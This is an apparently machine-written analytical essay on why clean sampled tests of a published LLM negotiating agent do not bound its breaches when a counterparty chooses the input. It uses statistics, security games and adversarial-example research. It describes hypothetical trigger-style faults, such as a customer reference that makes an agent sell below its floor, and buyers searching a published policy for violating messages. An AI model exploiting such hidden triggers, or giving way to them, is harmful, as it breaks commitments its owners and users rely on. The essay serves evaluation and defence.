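# Why i.i.d. test guarantees fail when a counterparty chooses the situation

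## What a clean sampled test of a disclosed policy establishes

Sampled testing measures how often an automated agent breaks a rule its owner wants it to keep. A tester draws situations at random, runs the agent in each and counts the breaches. Software engineers have long used the method on safety-critical programs, and doctors use the same arithmetic for surgical complications and drug side effects. Researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), including agents that bargain over prices.

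Take a seller that leaves its negotiations to such an agent. The seller publishes the agent's policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network. A situation is everything the policy receives as input when it acts, including the buyer's offers and messages. The seller also states a commitment, a property that the policy should have in every situation. In this case, the commitment is that the policy never sells below a floor price of $100. Because the policy is published, a buyer can run it and confirm that the copy in use is the advertised one, but the floor isn't written anywhere in a large network where a reader could look it up. So the seller adds a test report that covers 10,000 sampled negotiations, none of which ended below $100.

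The tester draws each negotiation independently from the same test distribution D, which fixes how likely each kind of buyer, product and opening offer is. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The violating set V contains the situations in which the policy commits a violation, and the violation rate p is the probability that a situation drawn from D lies in V. Many LLM agents act partly at random, so the same situation can lead to a violation on one run and not on the next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on testing learned agents, handles this by averaging over the chance events within a run as well as over the starting conditions. Doing the same here doesn't change the arithmetic below.

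### From zero violations to an upper bound

If a policy breaches its floor with probability p in each sampled negotiation, then n independent samples produce a clean test, with no observed violation, with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = 10,000, a policy that breaches its floor once in 1,000 negotiations has about a 0.005% chance of a clean test. At one breach in 10,000 the chance is 37%, and at one in 100,000 it is 90%. A clean test is therefore very strong evidence against a breach rate of one in 1,000, but only weak evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

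To get a bound, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean test would be a 5% event and rejects every higher rate. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The same formula, with a general error level in place of 0.05, appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is very nearly 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting series of endoscopic operations without a death. For the seller's 10,000 negotiations, the exact limit is 0.02995% and the rule gives 0.03%, or about one breach in 3,300 negotiations.

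A lower limit on the failure rate takes proportionally more clean tests. A limit of one in a million takes 2,995,731. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of bargaining in sequence, or three weeks with a thousand copies running at once. Uesato and colleagues say that reasonable confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes, and they give the example of a car that must drive 100 million miles.

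The classic example of a test that would take too long comes from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A negotiating agent is easier to test because simulated negotiations can run in parallel. But Butler and Finelli also point out that somebody has to judge whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

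### When the test does show violations

Suppose the report lists two sales below the floor. The same reasoning applies with "two or fewer violations" in place of "none". If k is the number of violations, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i negotiations out of n. At that rate, a result as good as the observed one or better would have only a 5% chance. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

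| Violations in 10,000 negotiations | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

These limits are one-sided. Some reports instead give a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower ends. A clean test of 10,000 then has an upper limit of 0.037%. Either convention is valid, but a reader comparing two reports should check that both use the same one.

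### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is a property of the testing procedure. If many testers each drew 10,000 fresh negotiations from D for the same policy and computed the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, at least 95% of the limits would lie at or above the true rate, whatever that rate was. The website Decision Science News illustrates this with histograms of upper limits for true rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, in which about 95% of the limits should fall above the true rate.

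Claiming a 95% chance that this particular policy's rate is below 0.03% requires a prior as well as the test result. A prior is a view of how plausible each rate was before the test. A flat prior gives almost the same limit, but someone has to defend that prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach. They conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. After seeing the seller complete 10,000 clean negotiations, the same observer should give about even odds that the next 10,000 will be clean too. If the true rate is 0.03%, the next 10,000 have a 95% chance of including at least one breach.

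The limit is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, chosen out of caution, can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends working with the full range of uncertainty. A seller that budgets for three breaches per 10,000 negotiations is treating the upper bound as the expected rate.

### The premises

The bound rests on four premises, and a report can fail on any of them without a single wrong number in it.

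The policy must stay fixed for the test result to apply. An LLM agent's policy includes its instructions, the surrounding software and the sampling settings as well as the network, so changing the prompt or retraining the network makes a new policy. A seller that finds two breaches and retrains the agent cannot simply leave them out of the results, because the retraining may have introduced a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a fix to safety-critical software is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix.

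The draws must be independent. Ten thousand light rewordings of 100 negotiations provide little more evidence than 100 independent draws, which limit the violation rate only to about 3%. The count must also include every batch the seller runs. A policy with a violation rate of 0.03% produces no violations in 10,000 draws about one time in twenty, so a seller that runs 14 such batches and publishes only the best has a slightly better than even chance of getting a clean one.

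The tester must also notice violations when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone reading a "no adverse effects" result to ask how thorough the search for them was. If the check catches only a fraction d of violations, a clean test bounds d × p rather than p, so the limit on p rises to about 3/(n × d). A check that misses half of the violations doubles the seller's limit to 0.06%.

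Prices are harder to check when agents negotiate in free text. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that a price mentioned in conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Their agents make offers through a separate structured channel, so a program can compare every binding price with the floor. This check covers only the price itself, so a seller's agent that accepts $100 and promises a $5 rebate in the accompanying message would still pass.

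The fourth premise is that later situations come from D as well.

### The operational profile

In software reliability engineering, a program's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in use. In Butler and Finelli's model of failure, software does not wear out, and it handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly. Failures look random because the environment supplies a stream of inputs, some of which trigger a fault. The violation rate therefore depends on both the policy and whatever supplies its situations.

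Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must therefore be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that a reliability figure applies only to a product "working in a particular environment". They observe that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could compare how demanding the two environments were.

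Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuity: a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software engineers can't, because software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A policy that keeps to its price floor with a very aggressive buyer may still go below it for a polite buyer who makes an odd request.

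A change in the profile can greatly increase the seller's violation rate. Suppose the policy breaches its floor in one of every 100 negotiations with buyers who claim an earlier written agreement, and never otherwise. If such buyers make up 1% of D, the violation rate is 0.01%, and the policy has a 37% chance of a clean test. If the seller then enters a market where half of all buyers make this claim, the rate rises to 0.5%, fifty times as high and well above the reported limit, although the policy has not changed.

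Breaking down the results by type of situation offers some protection. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups such as age bands. The seller's sample would contain only about 100 buyers with the written-agreement story, so the limit for that group alone is about 3%, compared with the headline figure of 0.03% for buyers overall.

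*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends sampled testing for software, most strongly at the highest safety level. The standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### A test of negotiating agents in 2026

TERMS-Bench, a benchmark for bargaining agents, is similar to the seller's test. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 LLM agents through 1,800 price negotiations each. Each agent played the buyer in half and the seller in the rest. It had a private limit that it was not allowed to cross, which for a seller was a floor price.

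The opponent is a program. For each negotiation, it draws a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance, and fixed formulas then set the probabilities that it accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. A language model only puts the decision into words. The test runs 100 negotiations for each combination of three kinds of bargaining problem and six opponent styles, which range from candid to hardball. In one kind of problem, no price suits both sides. An agent commits a "critical violation" if it makes an invalid move, names a price outside the permitted range or, as a seller, offers or accepts a price below its floor.

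Seven of the 13 agents had no critical violations, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, and GPT-4o-mini, which was by far the worst at getting a good price. The other six had between one and 37 each.

The results table lists the clean agents' violation rate as "0.00 ± 0.00", where the second number is a 95% margin of error. That margin understates the uncertainty. It appears to come from the textbook approximation 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate, because the same formula reproduces the 0.06 ± 0.11 listed for Gemma 4 31B, which had one violation. The formula gives zero whenever there are no violations, however small the sample. For an agent with no violations in 1,800 negotiations, the exact upper limit on the violation rate is 0.17%, or one in 600. For the 900 negotiations in which the agent was the seller, it is 0.33%.

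Even these limits assume 1,800 independent draws, and the benchmark departs from that in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of negotiations of each type in advance. The bound still holds for the average violation rate p, because when rates differ between types, the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − p)^n. Second, they reused each set of hidden draws across the three kinds of bargaining problem, which leaves about 600 separate sets. Counting only those as independent raises the limit to 0.5%.

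The fixed-policy premise further limits the result to the configurations tested. Every agent ran with the same wrapper and with random sampling switched off, and models with a reasoning setting ran at the highest one available. A company that deploys the same model at a lower reasoning setting is using an untested policy.

The test's profile, or mix of situations, also affects the violation rate. Zhang and colleagues designed the benchmark so that one third of the negotiations had no possible deal, and a real market may have a different proportion. This matters for GLM-5.1, which had 24 critical violations, a rate of 1.33%, and which they describe as breaching its price limit in the no-deal cases. If all 24 occurred in those cases, its rate there was 4%, and its overall rate in a real market would depend on how often buyer and seller have no price in common.

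Zhang and colleagues also replaced their synthetic prices with ones based on Amazon price histories and kept the same opponent program. The typical range of mutually acceptable prices shrank from 24.6% of the permitted range to 1.3%. Qwen3.6-Plus's score for capturing the available gains, 0.604 on the synthetic prices, fell by 0.112, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.032. These scores measure bargaining skill rather than violation rates, but they show how much an agent's measured behaviour can change when only the distribution of situations changes.

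The hardball opponent accounts for 300 of the 1,800 negotiations. It concedes little and its messages apply pressure, but it follows the same formulas against every agent and doesn't search for a message that would bring a particular seller below its floor. A buyer with a copy of the published policy can search for one, and the fourth premise then fails.

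## Why the bound does not carry over when the other party picks the situation

The seller's 0.03% limit applies to an average over the test distribution D, but the buyer chooses what to write to the agent. The buyer can look for one message, or one script of messages, that brings the price below $100, and then use it.

### An average and a maximum

Let v(s) be the probability that the policy commits a violation in situation s. For a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, v(s) is 1 inside the violating set V and 0 outside it. The violation rate is the average of v over the test distribution,

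p = Σ D(s) · v(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. For a deterministic policy this equals D(V), the share of sampled situations that lie in V. The clean test bounds that share and nothing else.

The reachable set R contains every situation the buyer is able to bring about. If the buyer picks from R with probabilities Q(s), the chance of a violation becomes Σ Q(s) · v(s). An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so the buyer can do no better than to put all the probability on the single worst situation. The result is the worst-case violation probability,

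w = max v(s), over all s in R.

D no longer appears in the formula. For a deterministic policy, w is 1 if R and V share any situation, however rarely D produces it, and 0 otherwise. For a policy that acts partly at random, w is the highest violation probability in any situation in R. Even a violation rate of exactly zero under D does not determine w, because D may assign zero probability to something a buyer can easily do. If all the simulated buyers write in English, the test provides no information about how the policy behaves with a buyer who writes in Welsh.

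The policy that breaches its floor in 1% of negotiations with buyers who claim an earlier written agreement could do so in two ways. If every wording of the claim works one time in 100, w is 1% for messages of this kind, and a buyer who can keep reopening the talks has even odds of a breach within 69 attempts. If one wording in 100 works every time and the rest never work, w is 100%, and a buyer who knows the wording needs one attempt. When the tester tries each wording only once, the expected number of breaches is the same in both cases.

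### Two policies with the same test report

Policy A never sells below $100. Policy B is identical, except that it sells at $50 to any buyer who quotes the customer reference 482913. References have six digits, and the test distribution makes all one million of them equally likely, so B's violating set has probability one in a million. A real fault would be messier and could arise in training without anyone planting it.

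A test of 10,000 draws finds no violations by B with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 99.0%. When it finds none, the reports for A and B are identical, because the two policies did the same thing in every sampled negotiation. But A's worst-case violation probability is 0 and B's is 1, since any buyer can type six digits.

So no formula can turn the report into a useful bound on w. Suppose a formula takes the test results and returns an upper limit on w, with a claimed reliability of 95% for every policy. For B, the limit has to be 1 in at least 95% of tests. If A is run on the same draws, its results differ from B's only in the 1% of tests that include the reference. The formula must therefore return 1, the worst possible limit, for A in at least 94% of tests, even though A is flawless. A formula that ignored the data and returned 1 in 95% of cases would be just as reliable.

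A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Three million draws would probably catch B but would probably miss a policy that gives way only when given one particular nine-digit reference. For any number of draws n, a violating set of mass 1/(100n) goes undetected about 99% of the time. To bound w, a tester also needs a fact that links what the buyer can do to what the test sampled, such as a limit on the buyer's choice.

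Policy C has the same violation rate as B but spreads it evenly, with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation in every situation. Its worst-case violation probability is also one in a million, so a buyer gains nothing by choosing the situation. C passes the test exactly as often as B, so a reader can't tell from the report whether a small risk is spread over all situations or concentrated in one.

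### The loss per negotiation

Say a breach costs the seller $500,000, as it would if the agent sold 10,000 units at $50 instead of $100. For policy B, the expected loss per negotiation is

- $0.50 at the true violation rate of one in a million,
- about $150 at the test's upper limit of 0.03%,
- $500,000 if the buyer chooses the situation and knows the reference.

The $150 figure is too low by a factor of more than 3,000 for a buyer who chooses the situation, even though it is 300 times the true average.

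Most buyers probably won't steer, but if a share q of them does, the expected loss is roughly $0.50 + q × $500,000. One steering buyer in a million doubles the seller's expected loss, and one in about 3,300 uses up the whole $150. The seller's expected loss therefore depends much more on q than on the violation rate, and the test contains no information about q.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on attacks against machine-learning systems, Goodfellow (2018) makes the same kind of calculation for image classifiers. One defence made a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so it was worth having only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the images. Goodfellow assumes for simplicity that this share doesn't depend on the classifier, but adds that attackers may in reality target more vulnerable classifiers. The seller has the same problem, because buyers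 can't steer towards a reference they don't know about, but once one buyer posts it online, q can rise from zero to nearly all buyers in a day.

### Who steers and who gains

A buyer who can choose the situation is dangerous only if they gain from the breach, and who gains depends on the kind of commitment.

The price floor is a refusal to concede, and it gives the seller bargaining power because a buyer who believes no message will change the answer stops asking. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $130 a unit. If the floor has no exceptions, the lowest price this buyer can get is $100. If there is an exception and the buyer finds it, the price is $50 and the seller bears the loss.

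A refusal may not stop a buyer from looking for an exception, even if none exists. A buyer who sees a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to save $500,000 would spend up to $50,000 looking for it, and would drag out the talks in the meantime. A clean test does little to discourage this, since B's report usually looks the same as A's. So even the owner of the flawless policy A faces these searches and delays, because policies like B exist.

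The roles change when the seller's agent makes a promise, for example to refund every faulty order. The seller saves money each time the agent refuses, and the buyer has relied on the test report. The agent's input includes information the buyer doesn't control, such as the warehouse's inspection note and the courier's delivery record. If some phrase in a delivery record makes the policy refuse a refund, the seller, or a courier working with the seller, can supply that phrase. The seller also trained the policy and ran the test, so it is the party most likely to know which inputs make the policy break the promise.

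Accomplices make such steering hard to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop or re-film the picture crudely, because the viewers want the stream to stay up and won't complain. A courier who shares in the savings won't report an odd delivery record either.

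| Commitment | Who gains from a breach and can steer towards it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: "never sells below $100" | The buyer | The seller |
| Promise: "refunds every faulty order" | The seller, or an accomplice such as the courier | The buyer who relied on it |
| Either kind, if outsiders can write to the agent | A rival who wants to damage the seller | The seller, and sometimes the buyer |
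| Either kind, if nobody who can steer gains | Nobody | The test's bound holds if situations still come from D |

The buyer's and seller's interests don't have to be exactly opposed. Goodfellow points out that an attacker's costs and benefits need not mirror the defender's, and that many attackers want one specific error rather than any error. A buyer wants a much lower price and has little use for a sale at $99.99, although that is also a violation. The worst-case violation probability is therefore an upper limit on how likely a self-interested buyer is to cause a violation. A buyer also needs no ill will to steer the situation. One who keeps whatever wording got the best price last time is moving towards the violating set, and may not know that the seller made a commitment.

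### The guard and the observant attacker

The standard model for this problem in security research is the Stackelberg security game. A defender first commits to a way of guarding a set of targets, and an attacker observes the commitment and then picks the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model, one that places checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one that assigns air marshals to flights.

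A guard who covers 99 of 100 sites and always leaves the same one open fails 1% of the time against a burglar who picks a site at random. An inspector who sampled sites at random would find the same failure rate. A burglar who has watched for a week goes to the open site and succeeds every time. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, a 2023 paper on several defenders who share the same targets, the attacker likewise goes to a target with the lowest total coverage.

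The defender's payoff is accordingly a minimum. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, write it as

u = min over i of [r_i · x_i + c_i · (1 − x_i)],

where x_i is the probability that target i has a guard, r_i is the defender's payoff if the attacker hits it while guarded, and c_i is the payoff if the attacker hits it unguarded. With r_i = 0 and c_i = −1 for all 100 sites, the fixed rota gives u = −1. If the guard instead draws the open site afresh each day, every x_i is 0.99 and u is −0.01. The guard covers just as many sites as before, but now the worst site is no worse than the average.

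Policy B corresponds to the fixed rota and policy C to the random one. The random rota works only while the day's draw stays secret. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that the attacker in these models knows how often a patrol visits a target but not whether it will be there at a given hour. Xu and colleagues calculate how a leak changes the defender's expected payoff in a small game with four targets and two guards. Against an attacker who knows only the probabilities, the payoff is 0. If the attacker can also see whether one particular target has a guard, the same probabilities yield −4/3 under one rota and −8/9 under another, and the best rota of all yields −1/3.

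Random sampling doesn't turn an LLM agent into policy C, because its chance of a violation can still vary between situations. Policy B could choose its words at random in every negotiation and still sell at $50 whenever it received the reference.

The model assumes that attackers watch the defender before acting, but real attackers may not. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to spot. They also prove that in a broad class of these games, a defender's best strategy against an attacker who watches is also a best response to one who doesn't, so the defender loses nothing by planning for the attacker who watches. The objection hardly applies to the seller, who has published the policy, so the buyer can observe it by downloading it.

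### What disclosure gives each side

An agent still has a reason to publish its policy, because a commitment that nobody can inspect is only a statement. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the name open-source game theory for the study of agents that can view one another's internal workings, as when one company reads another's bylaws. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, include neural network weights among the things an agent can disclose so that others can inspect it.

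The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who choose in secret both defect and get 1. In another version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code. CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. This is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing programs alone, and it exists only because each program can read the other.

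DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot. Two copies cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough.

Suppose a program uses a sampled test instead of a proof, and cooperates with any opponent that cooperated in 10,000 sampled matches against other programs. An opponent that cooperates with everyone except this program passes the test, then defects against it and scores 5 to the program's 0. DupocBot is safe from this because its proof is about the match it is about to play. The obvious repair is to test the opponent against the program itself, but if both programs do this, each may simulate the other forever,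 a difficulty that Duclaux and colleagues mention.

The buyer can't confirm the floor by reading a disclosed neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call neural network policies "opaque, high-dimensional parameter vectors" that other agents cannot understand. But the buyer can run the network on any number of messages. Publication thus gives the buyer weak evidence that the commitment is sound and an excellent way to find messages for which it fails.

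Experimental evidence indicates that access to a policy helps the opponent. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) had five LLMs write programs to beat fixed opponents in four programming games. The LLMs worked from the rules alone, from the rules plus a reconstruction of the opponent's code, or from the rules plus the true code. All five won most often with the true code and least often with the rules alone. The LLMs were prompted to prefer robust play to fragile exploits, so the experiment probably understates what a party looking for a single weakness to exploit would gain. It also measured wins rather than broken commitments.

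Secrecy wouldn't fully protect the seller either. The LLMs in the same study reconstructed the hidden program by watching it play and by writing opponents to provoke it. Across 12 models, the reconstructions closed 34% to 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starter program and the target. Rahmani and colleagues measured that gap over game states that came up in play, and warn that rare or deliberately induced states may matter disproportionately.

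In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), LLM agents played repeated games by submitting programs, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit weaknesses most often, but they took only a moderate amount from agents told to cooperate. This is some evidence that disclosure doesn't always end in ruin. However, the cooperative agents could rewrite their programs after every round, and they often added countermeasures. A seller who has published a fixed policy and tested that exact version can't do this without starting a new test.

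### The same point in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow lists two ways attackers break the i.i.d. assumption. They can send unusual inputs that don't come from the test distribution. They can also search for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so the inputs are no longer independent.

The second way needs no unusual inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary test images until one is misclassified, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then resubmits that image for the rest of the session. This raises the error rate to 99.51%. To keep it at 5% under this attack, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000, and even that would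 not be enough in a longer session.

Randomness in the classifier slows the attack. An error may not repeat, so the attacker has to track how often each input fails and settle on one that fails often. In the long run, the attacker still succeeds at that input's failure rate, which is v(s) above.

Against policy B, the same blind attack takes a million negotiations on average. At ten minutes each, an attacker running a thousand copies would finish in about a week and could then cause a breach in every real negotiation. Disclosure matters because it lets the attacker fail in private. Goodfellow's example is a building with a face-recognition system at the door. Intruders who have to test disguises in front of a guard risk arrest at each attempt. If the system is on sale, they can buy a copy, test disguises at home until one works, and go to the building only once.

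Gilmer and colleagues stress that a dangerous input can look ordinary. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and argue that it matters because "an adversary supplied it", not because the input itself is special. The customer reference 482913, for example, occurs in the test distribution as often as any other reference and does almost no harm until a buyer has a reason to type it.

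They also ask who moves first. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, then the method, however hostile, is just another distribution of inputs that the defender can sample. Even aggressive buyers therefore don't threaten the seller's bound if they behave the same way whatever the policy is, because the tester can sample their behaviour and use that distribution as D. The bound fails when the buyer's message depends on the policy, which the seller makes possible by publishing the policy first.

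Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) say in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that testing provides a lower bound on failures, where security needs an upper bound. This is consistent with the 0.03% limit, which is an upper bound on a different quantity, the share of the test distribution that lies in V. The lower bound is on the number of situations in V. A test that finds two violations shows that V contains at least two situations, and a test that finds none gives a lower bound of zero.

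Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million test inputs. A test with no failures would need about 300 million draws to support a bound that low. The dataset was chosen because it is easy to analyze mathematically, and the result doesn't necessarily extend to negotiating agents, but it shows that a violation rate of one in 100 million is not safe in general.

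Some reports contain a stronger-looking number. The tester draws a situation from D, searches for a small change to it that causes a failure, and reports how often the search succeeds. Researchers often call this adversarial robustness. Both Gilmer and colleagues and Goodfellow object that it is still an average over the starting points. In symbols, it estimates

Σ D(s) · max v(s′), over all small changes s′ of s,

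whereas a buyer who also chooses the starting point gets the largest of these maxima. If the seller reports that its testers could reword only 2% of sampled negotiations into a breach, a buyer can begin with one of the 2%.

The set of permitted changes may also be too narrow. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks restricted to small changes in each pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across the images, which left the digits readable, and it took a median of six attempts to make the classifier err.

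## Adjusting the bound to the other party's freedom of choice

The main objection to judging a policy by its worst case is that a buyer has to find a violating situation before using it. Policy B sells at $50 to anyone who quotes the customer reference 482913, so its worst-case violation probability is 1. But a buyer who has never heard of that reference has no reason to quote it, and if nobody ever does, the fault costs the seller nothing.

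Cryptographers rely on the same difference between a flaw existing and someone finding it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, and the function is secure as long as nobody can find two that do. But hash functions are designed to make that search infeasible, whereas nobody designed the seller's network to hide its faults, and the buyer has a copy to search. In one experiment, a directed search was 3,100 times faster than random sampling. A counterparty who already knows the trigger doesn't need to search.

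The objection still holds for many buyers. Some have time for only a few tries, and others control only part of the situation. If the tester knows such a limit, they can use it to relate what the buyer can do to what the test sampled, and so calculate a bound between the 0.03% for a buyer with no choice and the 100% for a buyer with complete choice.

### Repeated random tries

The least capable buyer has no idea where the fault lies and simply keeps negotiating, each time in a fresh situation drawn from the test distribution D. The chance of at least one violation in k tries is

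1 − (1 − p)^k.

For policy B, with p at one in a million, this comes to 63% after a million tries and 95% after three million.

The chance that someone finds B's fault depends on the total number of tries by everyone. If the seller handles a million ordinary negotiations a year, there is a 63% chance that some customer triggers the fault by accident within the year, and that customer may tell others. Tries on private copies of the published policy also count, and the seller can't see those.

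A clean test of n draws limits this chance. At the upper limit for p, (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, so the chance of a violation in k tries is at most 1 − 0.05^(k/n). With the seller's 10,000 draws, this maximum is 3% for 100 tries, 26% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. It stays below 5% only if all buyers together make no more than 171 tries. To stay below 5%, a tester generally needs about 58 clean draws for every later try.

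These figures are for the first violation. A buyer who finds one can use the same script again, as in Goodfellow's attack on image classifiers, and this greatly increases the number of violations. Over m negotiations, a buyer who always draws a fresh situation expects m · p violations. If the policy always does the same thing in the same situation, a buyer who replays the first success expects

m − (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^m) / p.

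This is roughly p · m²/2 while m · p is small, so the expected number of violations grows with the square of the number of negotiations. If p is 0.03%, the test's upper limit, a buyer with 100 negotiations expects 0.03 violations without replay and 1.5 with it. A buyer with 10,000 negotiations expects 3 without replay and about 6,800 with it. For policy B over three million negotiations, the expected number is 3 without replay and about two million with it.

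A tester can learn more from each draw by measuring v(s), the probability of a violation in that situation, instead of just recording whether one occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each query in a small sample, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitably transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

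They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − v(s₁)) · (1 − v(s₂)) · … · (1 − v(sₙ)).

This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer. The seller could run a similar test by recording the agent's probability of accepting less than $100 in each negotiation, including those where it held out. That would reveal a policy that often comes close to giving in.

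It would not expose policy B, because B's violation probability is exactly zero in every situation without the reference, so there is no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues warn that the evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

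### A limit on tilting the odds

A more capable buyer can make some situations likelier than they were in the test. If D(s) is the probability of situation s in the test and Q(s) its probability when the buyer chooses, the density ratio is Q(s)/D(s). Suppose this ratio is never above some number L. Then

Σ Q(s) · v(s) ≤ Σ L · D(s) · v(s) = L · p.

The proof replaces Q(s) in this line with something at least as large, so the violation probability is at most L times the violation rate. With the seller's limit of 0.03%, this bound is 3% for L = 100 and 30% for L = 1,000. When L is above about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100%, and the test no longer limits the violation probability.

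The bound holds however clever or well informed the buyer is, because L limits the buyer's control over the situation. Even a buyer with a complete list of violating situations could only raise the probability of each one by a factor of L, which would reach the bound exactly.

Buyers who claim an earlier written agreement make up 1% of D. If a buyer always makes this claim but otherwise behaves like the simulated buyers who made it, L is 100. If a buyer can set one feature that is split evenly in D, such as whether the order is urgent, L is 2, and each further independent feature of this kind doubles it. Eleven such features bring the limit to 61%, and twelve remove it. If a buyer quotes the reference 482913 every time, L is 1,000,000.

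Free text gives the buyer much more control than that. Any particular paragraph is so unlikely under D that a buyer who decides to send it pushes the density ratio above every useful value of L. If violations depended only on something coarse, such as the buyer's tone, only the density ratio for tone would matter. But a clean test doesn't show which features of a message could cause a neural network to commit a violation. The bound is more suitable when the buyer fills in a short form, or chooses a product while other people or chance determine the rest.

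#### The same bound in finance

Risk managers use a closely related quantity, conditional value at risk. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines it as the expected loss in the worst share α of cases. At a violation rate of 0.03%, the seller's average loss was $150 per negotiation. Breaches cost $500,000 each and make up 3% of the worst 1% of situations, so the conditional value at risk at the 1% level is $15,000.

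The average loss over the worst 1% of cases equals the largest expected loss that a buyer with L = 100 can cause by making any situation up to 100 times more likely. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that conditional value at risk at level α, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, equals the largest expected loss over all distributions whose density ratio is at most 1/α.

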